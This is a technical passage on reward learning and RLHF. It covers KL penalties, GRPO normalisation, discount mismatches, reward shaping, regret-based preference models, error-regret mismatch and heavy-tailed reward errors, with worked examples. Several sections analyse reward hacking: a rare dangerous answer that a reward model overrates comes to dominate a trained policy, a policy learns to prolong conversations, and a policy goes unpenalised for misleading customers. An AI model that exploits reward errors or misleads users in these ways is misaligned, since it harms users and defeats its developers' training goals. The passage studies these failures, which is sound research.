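The factor outside the bracket does not affect which policy is best for that prompt. In the original reward units, the penalty's weight is now βσ. Prompts whose responses have similar rewards get a weaker penalty, so the policy moves further on them than it would without the division.

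In the example with two equally likely responses and a reward gap of 1, σ is 0.5. With β = 0.5, the effective penalty weight is 0.25, and the better response has a 98% probability instead of 88%. If another prompt has a reward gap of only 0.1, σ is 0.05 and the effective penalty weight is 0.025, so the better response also has a 98% probability. Without dividing by σ, it would have 55%.

The division corrects an error if the small gap came from unreliable annotators, but it erases information if the improvement really is a tenth as valuable. The scores alone don't show which is the case.

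Kim and colleagues appear to invert this conversion. They write the penalty weight as α and state that dividing rewards by the standard deviation is equivalent to changing the weight to α/σ, but under their own objective, reward minus α times the divergence, the equivalent weight is ασ. In the example with a gap of 1 and α = 0.5, the printed version gives a weight of 1 and a probability of 73%, while direct calculation with the divided rewards gives 98%. α/σ is the weight needed with the divided rewards to recover the original policy. The mistake matters because it implies that low-variance prompts get a stronger penalty, when they get a weaker one.

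This algebra does not hold for GRPO as originally published, because σ is calculated from the current policy's responses and changes with the policy. Vojnovic and Yun also show that GRPO's built-in penalty acts like the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), so its best policy does not follow the exponential formula. For very large groups and two equally likely starting responses, solving their version of the objective gives the better response a probability of 95% at β = 0.5 and 99.96% at β = 0.04, a default they cite from a Hugging Face library. These probabilities are the same whether the reward gap is 1 or 0.001.

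If a developer subtracts the penalty from each reward before normalising, the division rescales the penalty too. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that this gives a different objective from adding the penalty after normalising.

When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, σ depends only on how many answers in the group are correct. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives it as √(k(G − k)) / G for k correct answers out of G. In a group of eight with one correct answer, σ is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the rewards. With four correct answers, σ is 0.5 and the division doubles them. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, σ is zero and the group gives no reward signal.

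This weighting can reverse the ranking of policies even when every reward is accurate. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that, with large groups and leaving aside the penalty, GRPO increases 2 arcsin(√p) on each prompt instead of the success rate p. Suppose two problems are equally common. Policy A solves them 70% and 85% of the time (77.5% on average), and policy B solves them 50% and 99% of the time (74.5% on average). The arcsine measure still ranks B higher, with a total of 4.51 against 4.33 for A, because it gives extra weight to improvements close to 100%. It also gives extra weight to improvements close to 0%, whereas pass@k favours only the hard problems.

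### What retuning the penalty can repair

When a change multiplies all rewards by the same c, multiplying β by c restores the original policy. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the best result makes this correction without knowing c. Copying a value of β from another project is risky, because β = 0.1 gives the penalty less weight relative to reward when a reward model's scores typically differ by 10 than when they differ by 1.

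Dividing all rewards by one standard deviation for the whole dataset makes values of β easier to compare. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) contrasts this with GRPO, which uses a separate standard deviation for each prompt. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) replaces GRPO's standard deviation with a single running estimate over all questions, so that questions further from their targets count for more. In one reported comparison, however, the difference in results was no larger than the variation between random seeds.

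Training to a fixed divergence also corrects for a global rescaling of the rewards. The developer sets a target, such as 0.33 nats, and adjusts β until the trained policy reaches it. As β falls, the best policy moves steadily further from the reference policy, so only one ratio of reward scale to β gives the target divergence. If the rewards double, the developer ends up with twice the β and the same policy. The target must be attainable, and in the example with two responses the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats.

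Neither method corrects for a multiplier c(x) that varies by prompt, because each adjusts only one number. Restoring the original policy would require a penalty weight of c(x)β on each prompt x.

Suppose two equally common prompts each have two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with a true reward gap of 1. With β = 0.5, the better response has a probability of 88% on both prompts, and the average divergence is 0.33 nats. If the learned rewards for one prompt double and the developer adjusts β to keep the average divergence at 0.33 nats, β rises to about 0.73. The better response's probability is then 80% on the unchanged prompt and 94% on the other, an average of 87%. The policy therefore earns slightly less true reward at the same average divergence from the reference policy.

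A separate β for each prompt works if the developer knows the multipliers. Matrenok and colleagues can calculate theirs before training from the reference policy's success rate on each problem, and they build a version of direct preference optimisation with a different β for every prompt. Developers can't calculate the multipliers that come from unreliable labels, because with one judgment per pair they can't tell whether a small fitted gap reflects confused annotators or a minor improvement. A separate divergence target for each prompt would cancel the unknown multiplier but, like GRPO's division, would also discard real differences in how much the prompts matter.

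## Changes in the timing of rewards

Most changes in the timing of rewards affect some behaviours more than others, so they can't be corrected as simply as a uniform change in reward size, which retuning the penalty weight can undo. A developer may train with a different discount factor or cut episodes short, or rewards may arrive late. The people who compare outputs may also weigh the future differently than the learning method assumes.

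### A different discount factor

Potential-based shaping at intermediate states cancels out of a trajectory's return only if the shaping and the return use the same discount factor. Comparisons of whole trajectories can't reveal this shaping, so a reward learned from them may contain it.

In the earlier example, the system can finish from state A for a reward of 8, or move to state B for no reward and finish from there for 10. If the judges discount at 0.9, the two routes are worth 8 and 9. Suppose B has a potential of 100, and A and the end state have a potential of 0. Shaping then adds 0.9 × 100 = 90 to the reward for moving to B and subtracts 100 from the reward for finishing from B, so the rewards on that route become 90 and −90. The route's return is still 90 − 0.9 × 90 = 9, so a learner that sees only comparisons of whole trajectories has no reason to prefer the original rewards to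 the shaped ones.

If the developer then trains with a discount factor of 0.99, the two additions no longer cancel. They sum to 90 − 0.99 × 100 = −9, so every route that reaches the end through B loses 9 points.

| | Finish from A | Go through B |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards, γ = 0.9 | 8 | 9 |
| Shaped rewards, γ = 0.9 | 8 | 9 |
| True rewards, γ = 0.99 | 8 | 9.9 |
| Shaped rewards, γ = 0.99 | 8 | 0.9 |

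The trained policy finishes from A and gives up 1.9 points of true return.

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 55 covers the case where the data cannot reveal shaping under one discount factor and the developer uses the learned reward with another. They prove that, whatever the true reward is, some of the reward functions that fit the data disagree as much as possible about how to rank policies under the new discount factor. The only exception is an environment in which actions have no influence on the next state. The proof uses the part of the shaping that no longer cancels under the new discount factor, which equals the difference between the discount factors times the potential. A large enough potential makes this part outweigh the true reward, and a large negative potential does the same in the opposite direction.

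The problem remains even if the two discount factors are close. With 0.9 and 0.901, a potential of 9,000 causes the same 9-point loss. But such a reward function would contain rewards in the thousands that almost cancel each other. The theorem shows only that the data don't rule out such a function, which is no reason to expect training to produce one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* suggests excluding such functions in advance, which works only if the true reward function is among those that remain.

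Skalse and Abate state the theorem for learning from demonstrations. It also applies to learning from comparisons that leave shaping undetermined, such as those between whole trajectories. It does not apply to noisy comparisons of fragments of any length, because these determine every reward if the learner knows the judge's discount factor and consistency.

The learner may also be wrong about the judge's discount factor. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that even a tiny error in the discount factor can put the learned reward at least half the maximum distance from the true one. Suppose the judge discounts at 0.99, and so values the route through B at 9.9, while the learner assumes 0.9. Rewards of 90 and −89 fit, since 90 − 0.9 × 89 = 9.9. Training at 0.9 still picks the right route, because the rewards were fitted with the same discount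 factor. If the developer learns the judge's real discount factor and trains at 0.99 without refitting the rewards, the route's value drops to 1.89 and the policy gets worse.

Some data carry no information about the discount factor, γ. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that when people compare single steps, there is no later reward to discount. Language models are usually trained on such comparisons, with each whole reply treated as one step. For example, an assistant might be able to answer a vague request immediately, scoring 3 and then 1 for the follow-up, or ask a clarifying question, scoring 1 and then 4 for the answer. The immediate answer is better if γ is below two-thirds, and the question is better if γ is higher. Comparisons of single replies could establish all four scores without showing which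 policy people would want.

### Episodes that stop early

After n steps, potential shaping leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the return. This term goes to zero only if the task never ends and γ is below 1. In a task with a time limit, it remains and depends on the state the policy has reached when time runs out.

Suppose a robot's episode lasts ten steps, with no discounting and a starting potential of 0. One policy earns 3 and ends in a state with a potential of 5, while another earns 6 and ends in a state with a potential of 0. The shaped returns are 8 and 6, so the worse policy scores higher. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) proposes using a potential of zero for whichever state ends the episode. The last step then removes the accumulated shaping bonus, and the returns are 3 and 6 again. The same state now has a potential of 5 in the middle of an episode and 0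 at the end, so the shaping has to depend on the time step.

An engineer who wrote the potentials can make this correction, but a developer with a learned reward model usually can't, because the model outputs only the total reward and not the potentials within it. In the example with states A and B, the shaped rewards of 90 and −90 gave the right return for the complete route. But if the developer shortens training episodes to one step, moving to B earns 90 and finishing from A earns 8. The policy then learns to move to B, even though it earns no true reward before the episode ends.

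### A free constant per step

Comparisons between fragments of equal length also can't determine whether a learner has added a constant c to the reward for every step. In a ten-step comparison, both fragments gain 10c, so the predicted preference stays the same. The constant is harmless unless a policy can influence how long an episode lasts.

For example, one policy finishes in 3 steps with a total reward of 1, and another takes 10 steps and earns 1.5. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each step reverses their order:

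| | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original total | 1 | 1.5 |
| After subtracting 0.1 per step | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The order switches once more than about 0.07 is subtracted from the reward at each step. A developer who standardises step rewards by subtracting their mean is choosing this constant, and equal-length comparisons provide no evidence for or against the choice.

Knox and colleagues describe a task with a reward of −1 per step until the system reaches a goal, where the best policy takes the shortest path. If the learned reward is +1 per step instead, the best policy never reaches the goal. Yet both reward functions imply the same preferences between segments of equal length. In their grid-world experiments, a learner that ignored this problem performed extremely poorly with both simulated and human preferences. They suspect the problem partly explains why researchers so often make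 every episode the same length.

Another remedy is to pad fragments in which the episode ends with empty steps that have a reward of 0. In a ten-step comparison between the two policies above, the constant then counts 3 times for the short episode and 10 times for the long one. The original rewards predict that people will choose the short episode 38% of the time, and the reduced rewards predict 55%, so the learner can now distinguish them from the data. This requires annotators to see fragments in which the episode ends and to judge them assuming that nothing further will happen.

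A chat model that receives one score per reply doesn't have this problem within the reply, because the constant is added only once, regardless of length. The problem returns if a developer adds up scores for separate reasoning steps. The total for a twelve-step solution then includes the constant nine more times than the total for a three-step solution.

### Delayed rewards

Suppose every reward in an endless task arrives five steps late. The delay multiplies the weight of each reward by γ⁵, which is 0.59 when γ = 0.9. Scaling every reward by the same positive factor doesn't change the ranking of policies. If training also applies a KL penalty at the time of each action, the delay has the same effect as multiplying the penalty weight β by 1.69.

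A random delay has a similar effect if it is independent of what the system does. The common factor is then the average of γ^d, where d is the length of the delay.

The ranking of behaviours can change when the reward's delay depends on the behaviour. For example, suppose a programming assistant can make small fixes, which reviewers approve after one step for a reward of 1, or larger improvements, which take ten steps to review and earn 1.5. With γ = 0.9, the small fix is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 when the assistant makes it, and the larger improvement is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 1.5 = 0.52. Training on these rewards therefore teaches the assistant to prefer work that people can check quickly, even though the larger improvement would be worth more if both took equally long to review.

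A developer who knows the length of each delay can correct for it by dividing the reward by γ once for each step of delay. The late reward of 1.5 becomes 1.5 / 0.9¹⁰ = 4.3, which discounts to 1.5 at the time of the action. Assigning the reward to the step of the action that produced it gives the same result. Setting γ to 1 also removes the distortion, provided every reward arrives before the episode ends.

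That condition can fail even when the delay is constant. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, every reward arrives three steps late, and there is no discounting. One policy earns 1 on each of the first five steps, and another earns 6 on the last step. The second policy earns more, but its reward arrives after the episode ends, so training records 5 for the first policy and 0 for the second. Penalties can also arrive too late. If customers complain only after a conversation has closed, a policy that misleads them in its last message receives no penalty for it during training.

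The developer can keep episodes open until all rewards have arrived. Delivering every pending reward when the episode stops is simpler, but it shortens the delay for rewards earned near the end. With γ below 1, those rewards then count too much relative to earlier ones.

### Hyperbolic discounting

Discounting with a fixed γ is called exponential discounting. People seem to behave differently. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive behavioural research in favour of hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight

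1 / (1 + kt).

A larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, the first step of delay halves a reward's weight, while the tenth reduces it by only 9%.

Under hyperbolic discounting, where a reward r delayed by t steps is worth r/(1 + kt), adding the same delay to every reward can change which one is preferred. With k = 1, a reward of 10 now is better than a reward of 15 one step later, which is worth 7.5. If both are delayed by five more steps, they are worth 10/6 (about 1.7) and 15/7 (about 2.1), so the larger reward is better.

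Skalse and Abate illustrate the consequences with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. Before the purchase, with k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

It is therefore unclear which policy is best. A resolute person follows the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership expecting to exercise, then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and never buys the membership. All three would act alike with exponential discounting, and Skalse and Abate cite proofs that it is the only form of discounting that avoids such changes of mind.

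A learner that assumes exponential discounting cannot fit all of this person's judgments, whatever rewards it chooses. The person rates buying a membership and going home 1 point worse than going straight home and, after the purchase, rates exercising 1 point worse than going home. Under exponential discounting, buying and exercising must then be 1 + γ points worse than going straight home, but the person rates that plan 1 point better. The fitted reward is a compromise that depends on how many comparisons of each kind the data contain. If annotators judge only complete plans, the trained system will recommend buying the membership and exercising. If they also judge many situations in which the effort is about to begin, it may recommend staying at home.

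A reward learned from a person's behaviour may produce the wrong behaviour when used with a different form of discounting, even if the learner knew exactly how the person discounts. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every task of limited length, if two discount rules give the next step different weights relative to the present, then for any true reward there is another that produces the same behaviour under one rule but different behaviour under the other. For example, hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 gives the next step half the weight of the present, so a reward learned from a person who discounts this way is not guaranteed to produce the right behaviour when a developer trains with γ = 0.99. If the two rules first differ at a later step that a task can reach, the problem still arises in some environment.

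### Whether people add up rewards

Even with the right discounting, the learner has to assume how people compare two fragments of behaviour, usually that they add up the rewards within each one. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where a fragment starts and where it leads. In one example, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

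They propose that people compare the regret of each fragment, meaning the return lost by its actions compared with the best possible ones. If V(s) is the best return available from state s and outcomes involve no chance, this is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)).

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the system reaches a goal six steps away. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a reward sum of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer each half the time. Moving towards the goal has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, and moving away has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer moving towards the goal 98% of the time.

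When outcomes involve chance, preferences under the regret model depend on the quality of the decision, not on luck. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and the alternative is a certain 0. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so a judge who compares regret and never errs prefers taking it even when it loses. If the win were only 9, the same judge would prefer the certain 0. A judge who adds up rewards ranks winning first, then the certain 0, then losing in both cases. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret comparisons determine the best policies even when judges never err and the learner doesn't know the discount factor, which summed-reward comparisons don't guarantee. However, the judges have to supply the extra information, so they must already know which decisions are best.

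To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge how a delivery van drove on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and roads, roadblocks and coins had small costs or benefits. The workers learned these values as amounts of money, practised driving the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short fragments of driving. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

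| Model | Loss on held-out preferences |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model's loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for a coin flip. The regret model is better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the fragment that improved the van's position more, which is stronger evidence that they consider more than summed reward.

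Knox and colleagues also trained policies on rewards learned from these preferences. With large training sets, both the regret model and the summed-reward model led to nearly optimal policies, although the regret model usually did slightly better. With small training sets, the regret model succeeded more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than acting at random without it. However, the experiment also favoured the regret model, because the workers had been taught the rewards and those who misunderstood the task had been removed. Annotators who judge medical advice or computer code may be much less able than these workers to recognise the best course of action.

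### What happens under the wrong assumption

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study what a reward model learns when people compare options by regret but the model is trained as if they compared summed rewards. The model then learns each action's advantage, which is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, minus the return from acting optimally throughout. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and the others have negative advantages.

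If the learner estimates these numbers exactly, treating them as rewards does little harm. They are the true rewards after potential shaping, averaged over possible next states, with each state's potential equal to the best return available from it. The best policies therefore stay the same, whatever discount factor γ is chosen later, because they have no loss at any step to discount. The ranking of imperfect policies can still change. A mistake that loses 2 units of return now is less serious than one that loses 2.1 ten steps later if γ = 1, but more serious if γ = 0.9.

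Learning can be faster with estimated advantages as rewards than with the true rewards, since the estimated advantage of each action already reflects its long-term consequences. In simulations on 100 small tasks, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when it used the estimated advantages.

A constant error in the advantage estimates can cause problems. Suppose moving towards a goal has an advantage of 0 and moving away has −2. Going forward and back then loses 2 in total, so the policy gains nothing by it. If the learner's estimates are all 1.1 too high, the two moves earn 1.1 and −0.9, for a gain of 0.2 per round trip. Without discounting, the policy can keep collecting this gain forever and never reach the goal. If every such loop loses reward instead, training will favor policies that end the episode, even in a task that should continue.

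Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 simulated runs. In each, they compared a policy that planned ahead using the estimates as rewards with one that took the action with the highest estimate in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of those fitted the explanation. Padding the fragments with empty steps after the end moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, but didn't fully remove the error.

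The learner could also subtract a number from the estimates in each state so that the highest is 0. In 90 small simulated tasks, this eliminated every difference between the two kinds of policy. But Knox and colleagues advise against it, because it can change the best policy if people do add up rewards. In the example with states A and B, the reward for the only available action in B would drop from 10 to 0, and the policy would finish from A.

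This asymmetry is a good reason to assume that people compare summed reward. A learner that makes this assumption and plans ahead can do well whether people compare sums or regret, as long as it controls the constant. A learner that wrongly assumes regret and picks the highest-scoring action in each state ignores the future. Summed reward is also much easier to compute, because the regret model needs an estimate of the best possible behaviour each time the learner revises the rewards. The two models agree when outcomes are deterministic and both fragments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, as when people compare complete answers to a single question.

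In the middle of a conversation, a reply's immediate value can differ from its value once later turns are counted. Developers usually train a chat model to maximise the score of its next reply, which Knox and colleagues point out amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns. If annotators score only a reply's immediate value, the model will undervalue clarifying questions. If their scores already account for where each reply leads, the highest-scoring reply is the right choice without further planning. The training procedure is the same in both cases, and Knox and colleagues' data on delivery vans can't show which way annotators score chat replies.

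The difference matters if a developer starts adding up scores over a whole conversation. If the scores reflect only immediate value, adding them up accounts for the later effects that each score leaves out, but if they already include future value, it is unnecessary and lets the free constant affect the policy. For example, a reward model whose scores are all 0.5 too high would give a twenty-turn conversation 5 points more than a ten-turn one for its length alone, and the policy would learn to prolong conversations.

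## Why accuracy on training comparisons does not limit the loss after training

Pairwise accuracy is an average over the test comparisons, so misjudging a response that almost never appears in them barely lowers it. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more common, including those the reward model overrates, so a response too rare to affect accuracy before training can make up most of the output afterwards.

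### A rare response with a high score

Suppose an assistant gives a certain piece of dangerous advice in one of every thousand responses to a prompt. The true reward of this advice is −10, but the reward model scores it 10. All other responses have true rewards and scores very close to 0, and the reward model orders them correctly.

If developers test the reward model on pairs of the assistant's responses, about 0.2% of the pairs contain the dangerous advice, so accuracy is 99.8%. A test of 500 pairs has a 37% chance of containing none of the advice.

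With β = 1, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the dangerous advice a probability of

0.001 × e¹⁰ / (0.001 × e¹⁰ + 0.999) ≈ 96%.

| β | Probability of the dangerous advice | Average true reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | −0.01 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7% | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 13% | −1.3 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 96% | −9.6 | 6.4 |

The reward model's accuracy also drops, to about 2% on pairs of different responses from the policy trained at β = 1. Its scores haven't changed, but nearly every such pair now includes the one response it gets wrong.

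Being rare before training does little to prevent a response from making up most of the output afterward, because training multiplies its probability by exp(r/β), which grows exponentially with its score r. A response with starting probability p reaches that point roughly when its score exceeds the others' by more than β × log(1/p). At β = 1, that is 6.9 points for a one-in-a-thousand response and 13.8 points for a one-in-a-million response.

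Underrating a response does less damage than overrating one. If the reward model underrates a rare good response, training removes it, and the policy loses only the small amount that response contributed. The policy also misses a chance to improve.

Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness because it picks the dangerous advice whenever at least one of the n draws contains it. That happens 1.6% of the time with 16 draws and 63% of the time with 1,000.

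### Error-regret mismatch

Fluri and colleagues named this problem error-regret mismatch in their 2024 paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given data distribution, a mismatch occurs when a learned reward function has a low average error on the data but a policy that maximises that function has high regret. In the example, the average error is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02. Without a penalty, the best policy under the learned reward always gives the dangerous advice and has a regret of 10.

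A low enough error does rule this out if the data include every possible response. Suppose each response makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is ε. Then no response has an error above ε/p, so each policy's average true reward is within ε/p of its average learned reward. Under the learned reward, the chosen policy scores at least as well as the truly best policy, so the regret is at most 2ε/p.

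This guarantee is useless in practice for text. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. No reward model could be accurate enough to make 2ε/p small.

No error threshold is safe for all data, either. However small a threshold ε a developer sets, the dangerous advice could make up less than ε/20 of the data, and a reward model with an error of 20 on that advice would still pass.

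The KL penalty limits how much more common a response can become. If the scores span a range W, the best penalised policy multiplies no response's probability by more than exp(W/β). The average error under that policy is therefore at most exp(W/β) times the average error under the reference policy. With W = 10, this factor is 7.4 at β = 5 but 22,000 at β = 1. At a small β, the bound guarantees a small average error only if the reward model is extremely accurate under the reference policy.

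### What a bound with a coverage term requires

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that measures coverage directly. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and compare two values of the penalised objective for the same policy. Ĵ is the developer's estimate, from the learned reward and a finite sample. J* is the exact value under the true reward. The estimate also clips the log ratio ℓ = log(π/π_ref) to lie between −τ and τ, because rare extreme values make it noisy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

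|Ĵ − J*| ≤ (1 + 2βτ) × [√(log(4/δ) / 2n) + √(log(4/δ) / 2nK)] + C × √L + β × E|ℓ − ℓ_τ|.

The first term is sampling error from using only n prompts and K responses to each. The factor 1 + 2βτ is the width of the range of possible penalised rewards for one response. With 1,000 prompts, 4 responses to each, β = 0.1, τ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.14. With 100,000 prompts, it falls to 0.014. These values apply to a policy fixed before the evaluation, but a developer who uses the same 1,000 prompts to choose among 20 saved versions of the policy needs a larger term, 0.19.

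The last term is β times the average amount that clipping removes from the log ratio ℓ, where ℓ_τ is the clipped value. Larger samples don't reduce this term. Raising τ reduces it but increases the sampling term.

The middle term is the relevant one for mismatch. L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution, and C is the coverage coefficient. C is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio of each response's probability under the trained policy to its probability in the training data. If the two distributions are identical, C is 1.

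To apply the bound to the dangerous advice, we map the rewards from the range −10 to 10 onto 0 to 1 and divide β by 20 to match. The advice then has a true reward of 0 and a score of 1, so L is 0.001 and √L is about 0.032. For the policy trained at β = 1 before rescaling, C is about 30 and the middle term is 0.96 out of a possible 1. The actual error in the policy's average reward is also 0.96, so the bound is not too loose here. At β = 2 before rescaling, C is 4.2 and the middle term is 0.13.

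Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of one coefficient for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses at the worst prompt. If medical questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts but 20% of those in use, the prompt coefficient is about 2.2, even if the policy hasn't changed.

The KL divergence that developers usually monitor can be small while C is large. If training raises one response's probability from one in a million to 1%, the divergence is only 0.08 nats but C is 10.

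This bound concerns the error in evaluating one policy, which is different from regret. To limit regret, the middle term has to be applied twice. If training finds the policy with the highest penalised objective under the learned reward, that policy's true objective falls short of the best by at most

(C for the trained policy + C for the best policy) × √L.

The guarantee therefore holds under the coverage assumption that the training data include the typical outputs of both policies often enough to keep both coefficients small. Every response that either policy can produce must also have nonzero probability in the data.

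L must also be small, and it can't be determined from pairwise labels, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. High accuracy doesn't ensure a small L, because accuracy doesn't depend on the spacing of the scores. A large L can also be harmless, since adding a constant to every score raises L without changing the ranking of policies.

Tang and colleagues suggest comparing responses closer to what the current policy writes, which lowers C. In the example, about 8% of pairs from the policy trained at β = 1 would contain the dangerous advice and a harmless response, compared with 0.2% before training. Annotators would find the mistake quickly.

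### When actions have different results

The distribution can also shift because the environment changes. In the earlier tutoring example of S'-redistribution, students solve the next exercise 80% of the time after an explanation, so the true reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, averages 0.8. Suppose new students succeed only 60% of the time, so the average true reward drops to 0.6.

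Rewards of −3.4 for success and 17.6 for failure also average 0.8 with the old students, but they average 5 with the new ones. Because the two groups weight success and failure differently, we could choose two rewards that keep the first average at 0.8 and make the second any number. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. If S'-redistribution doesn't change the data, an action's expected learned reward could be any number wherever the probabilities of its results have changed.

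Skalse and Abate describe a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward function gives 1 for every move that ends further right and −1 for every move that ends further left. A second could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both give an average reward of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. On a dry grid, where the robot always moves straight, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

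They also prove that a change in a single state can make some reward functions that fit the data disagree as much as possible about how to rank policies. As with changes in the discount factor, a small change has a large effect only if the rewards are extreme. If the students' success rate fell only to 79%, an average reward of 5 would require rewards of about −83 for success and 337 for failure. Limiting the size of the rewards therefore gives some protection. If an action's possible rewards span a range of W, moving 1% of the probability between its results changes its average reward by at most 0.01W.

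The theorem covers demonstrations and any other data that depend only on the expected value of each action. That includes comparisons by people who judge the quality of decisions and ignore luck, as in the regret model of Knox and colleagues. The theorem does not cover noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, because the judge sees whether the student succeeded. With unlimited data of this kind, redistribution affects only transitions that never occurred in training. For example, a coding assistant might learn from sessions in which every test finished and then encounter tests that time out.

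The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state, because redistribution is otherwise impossible. Without that dependence, the explanation has a single score, which stays at 0.8 when the true average drops to 0.6. This error is limited, but the reward model's score cannot reflect that the students are failing more often.

Potential shaping can also make such rewards favor the wrong action. In the earlier example with states A and B, shaping added a reward of 90 for moving from A to B and subtracted it at the next step. If that action now ends the task immediately, it is worth 0, but a reward that ignores the next state still gives it 90. The policy will choose it over finishing normally for a reward of 8.

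A reward that depends on the next state avoids this problem, because its shaping still cancels when the transition probabilities change. A reward learned from unlimited noisy comparisons of trajectories would therefore transfer to new dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same and every transition that matters could occur in training. Data from several environments also help. For example, given the explanation's average reward for each group of students, the learner could solve for the rewards of success and failure.

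### Errors with heavy tails

In the dangerous-advice example, a penalty weight β of 5 kept the damage small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors for which no penalty weight is large enough to do this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The learned reward equals the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t above 0. Suppose the chance that a response from the reference policy scores above x is 1/x³, which is heavy-tailed, or e^(−x), which is not. A new policy raises the chance of exceeding some high score to 10 divided by that score, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. This raises the average score by about 10 or more in both cases, but the new policy's divergence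 from the reference policy differs greatly between them.

| High score | New chance of exceeding it | Divergence with heavy tail (nats) | Divergence with light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the new policy acts like the reference policy 99.999% of the time. If the extreme scores come from errors, its true reward is almost unchanged, yet its average score has risen by at least 10 with almost no divergence from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy tail, for any target average score and any positive limit on divergence, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The formula for the best penalised policy then does not apply, because the normalising sum Z(x) is infinite.

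Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing, which might also raise the true reward. They are more pessimistic about training to a fixed divergence because, they argue, once the average score is large, the policy gains more by making its errors more extreme than by improving its answers.

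A reward model that reads texts of limited length has a highest possible score, so strictly speaking its scores can't have a heavy tail. In practice, what matters is whether they behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that training can reach. Capping the scores prevents the failure but can introduce another. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system with capped rewards, which would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

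If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises the average true reward without limit. This result depends on independence. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 get random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored perfectly. Selecting for higher and higher scores then mostly picks responses from that range with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average quality of the selected responses tends to 0. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because the better responses in that range need smaller errors to reach a high score, but average quality still stops improving.

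Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would take about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about extreme scores in those two models, but the largest sample of ordinary model-written text had 16,000 responses, too few to reveal a one-in-a-million mistake. Other researchers have measured true reward falling during long training runs, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on quality.

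### Typical errors

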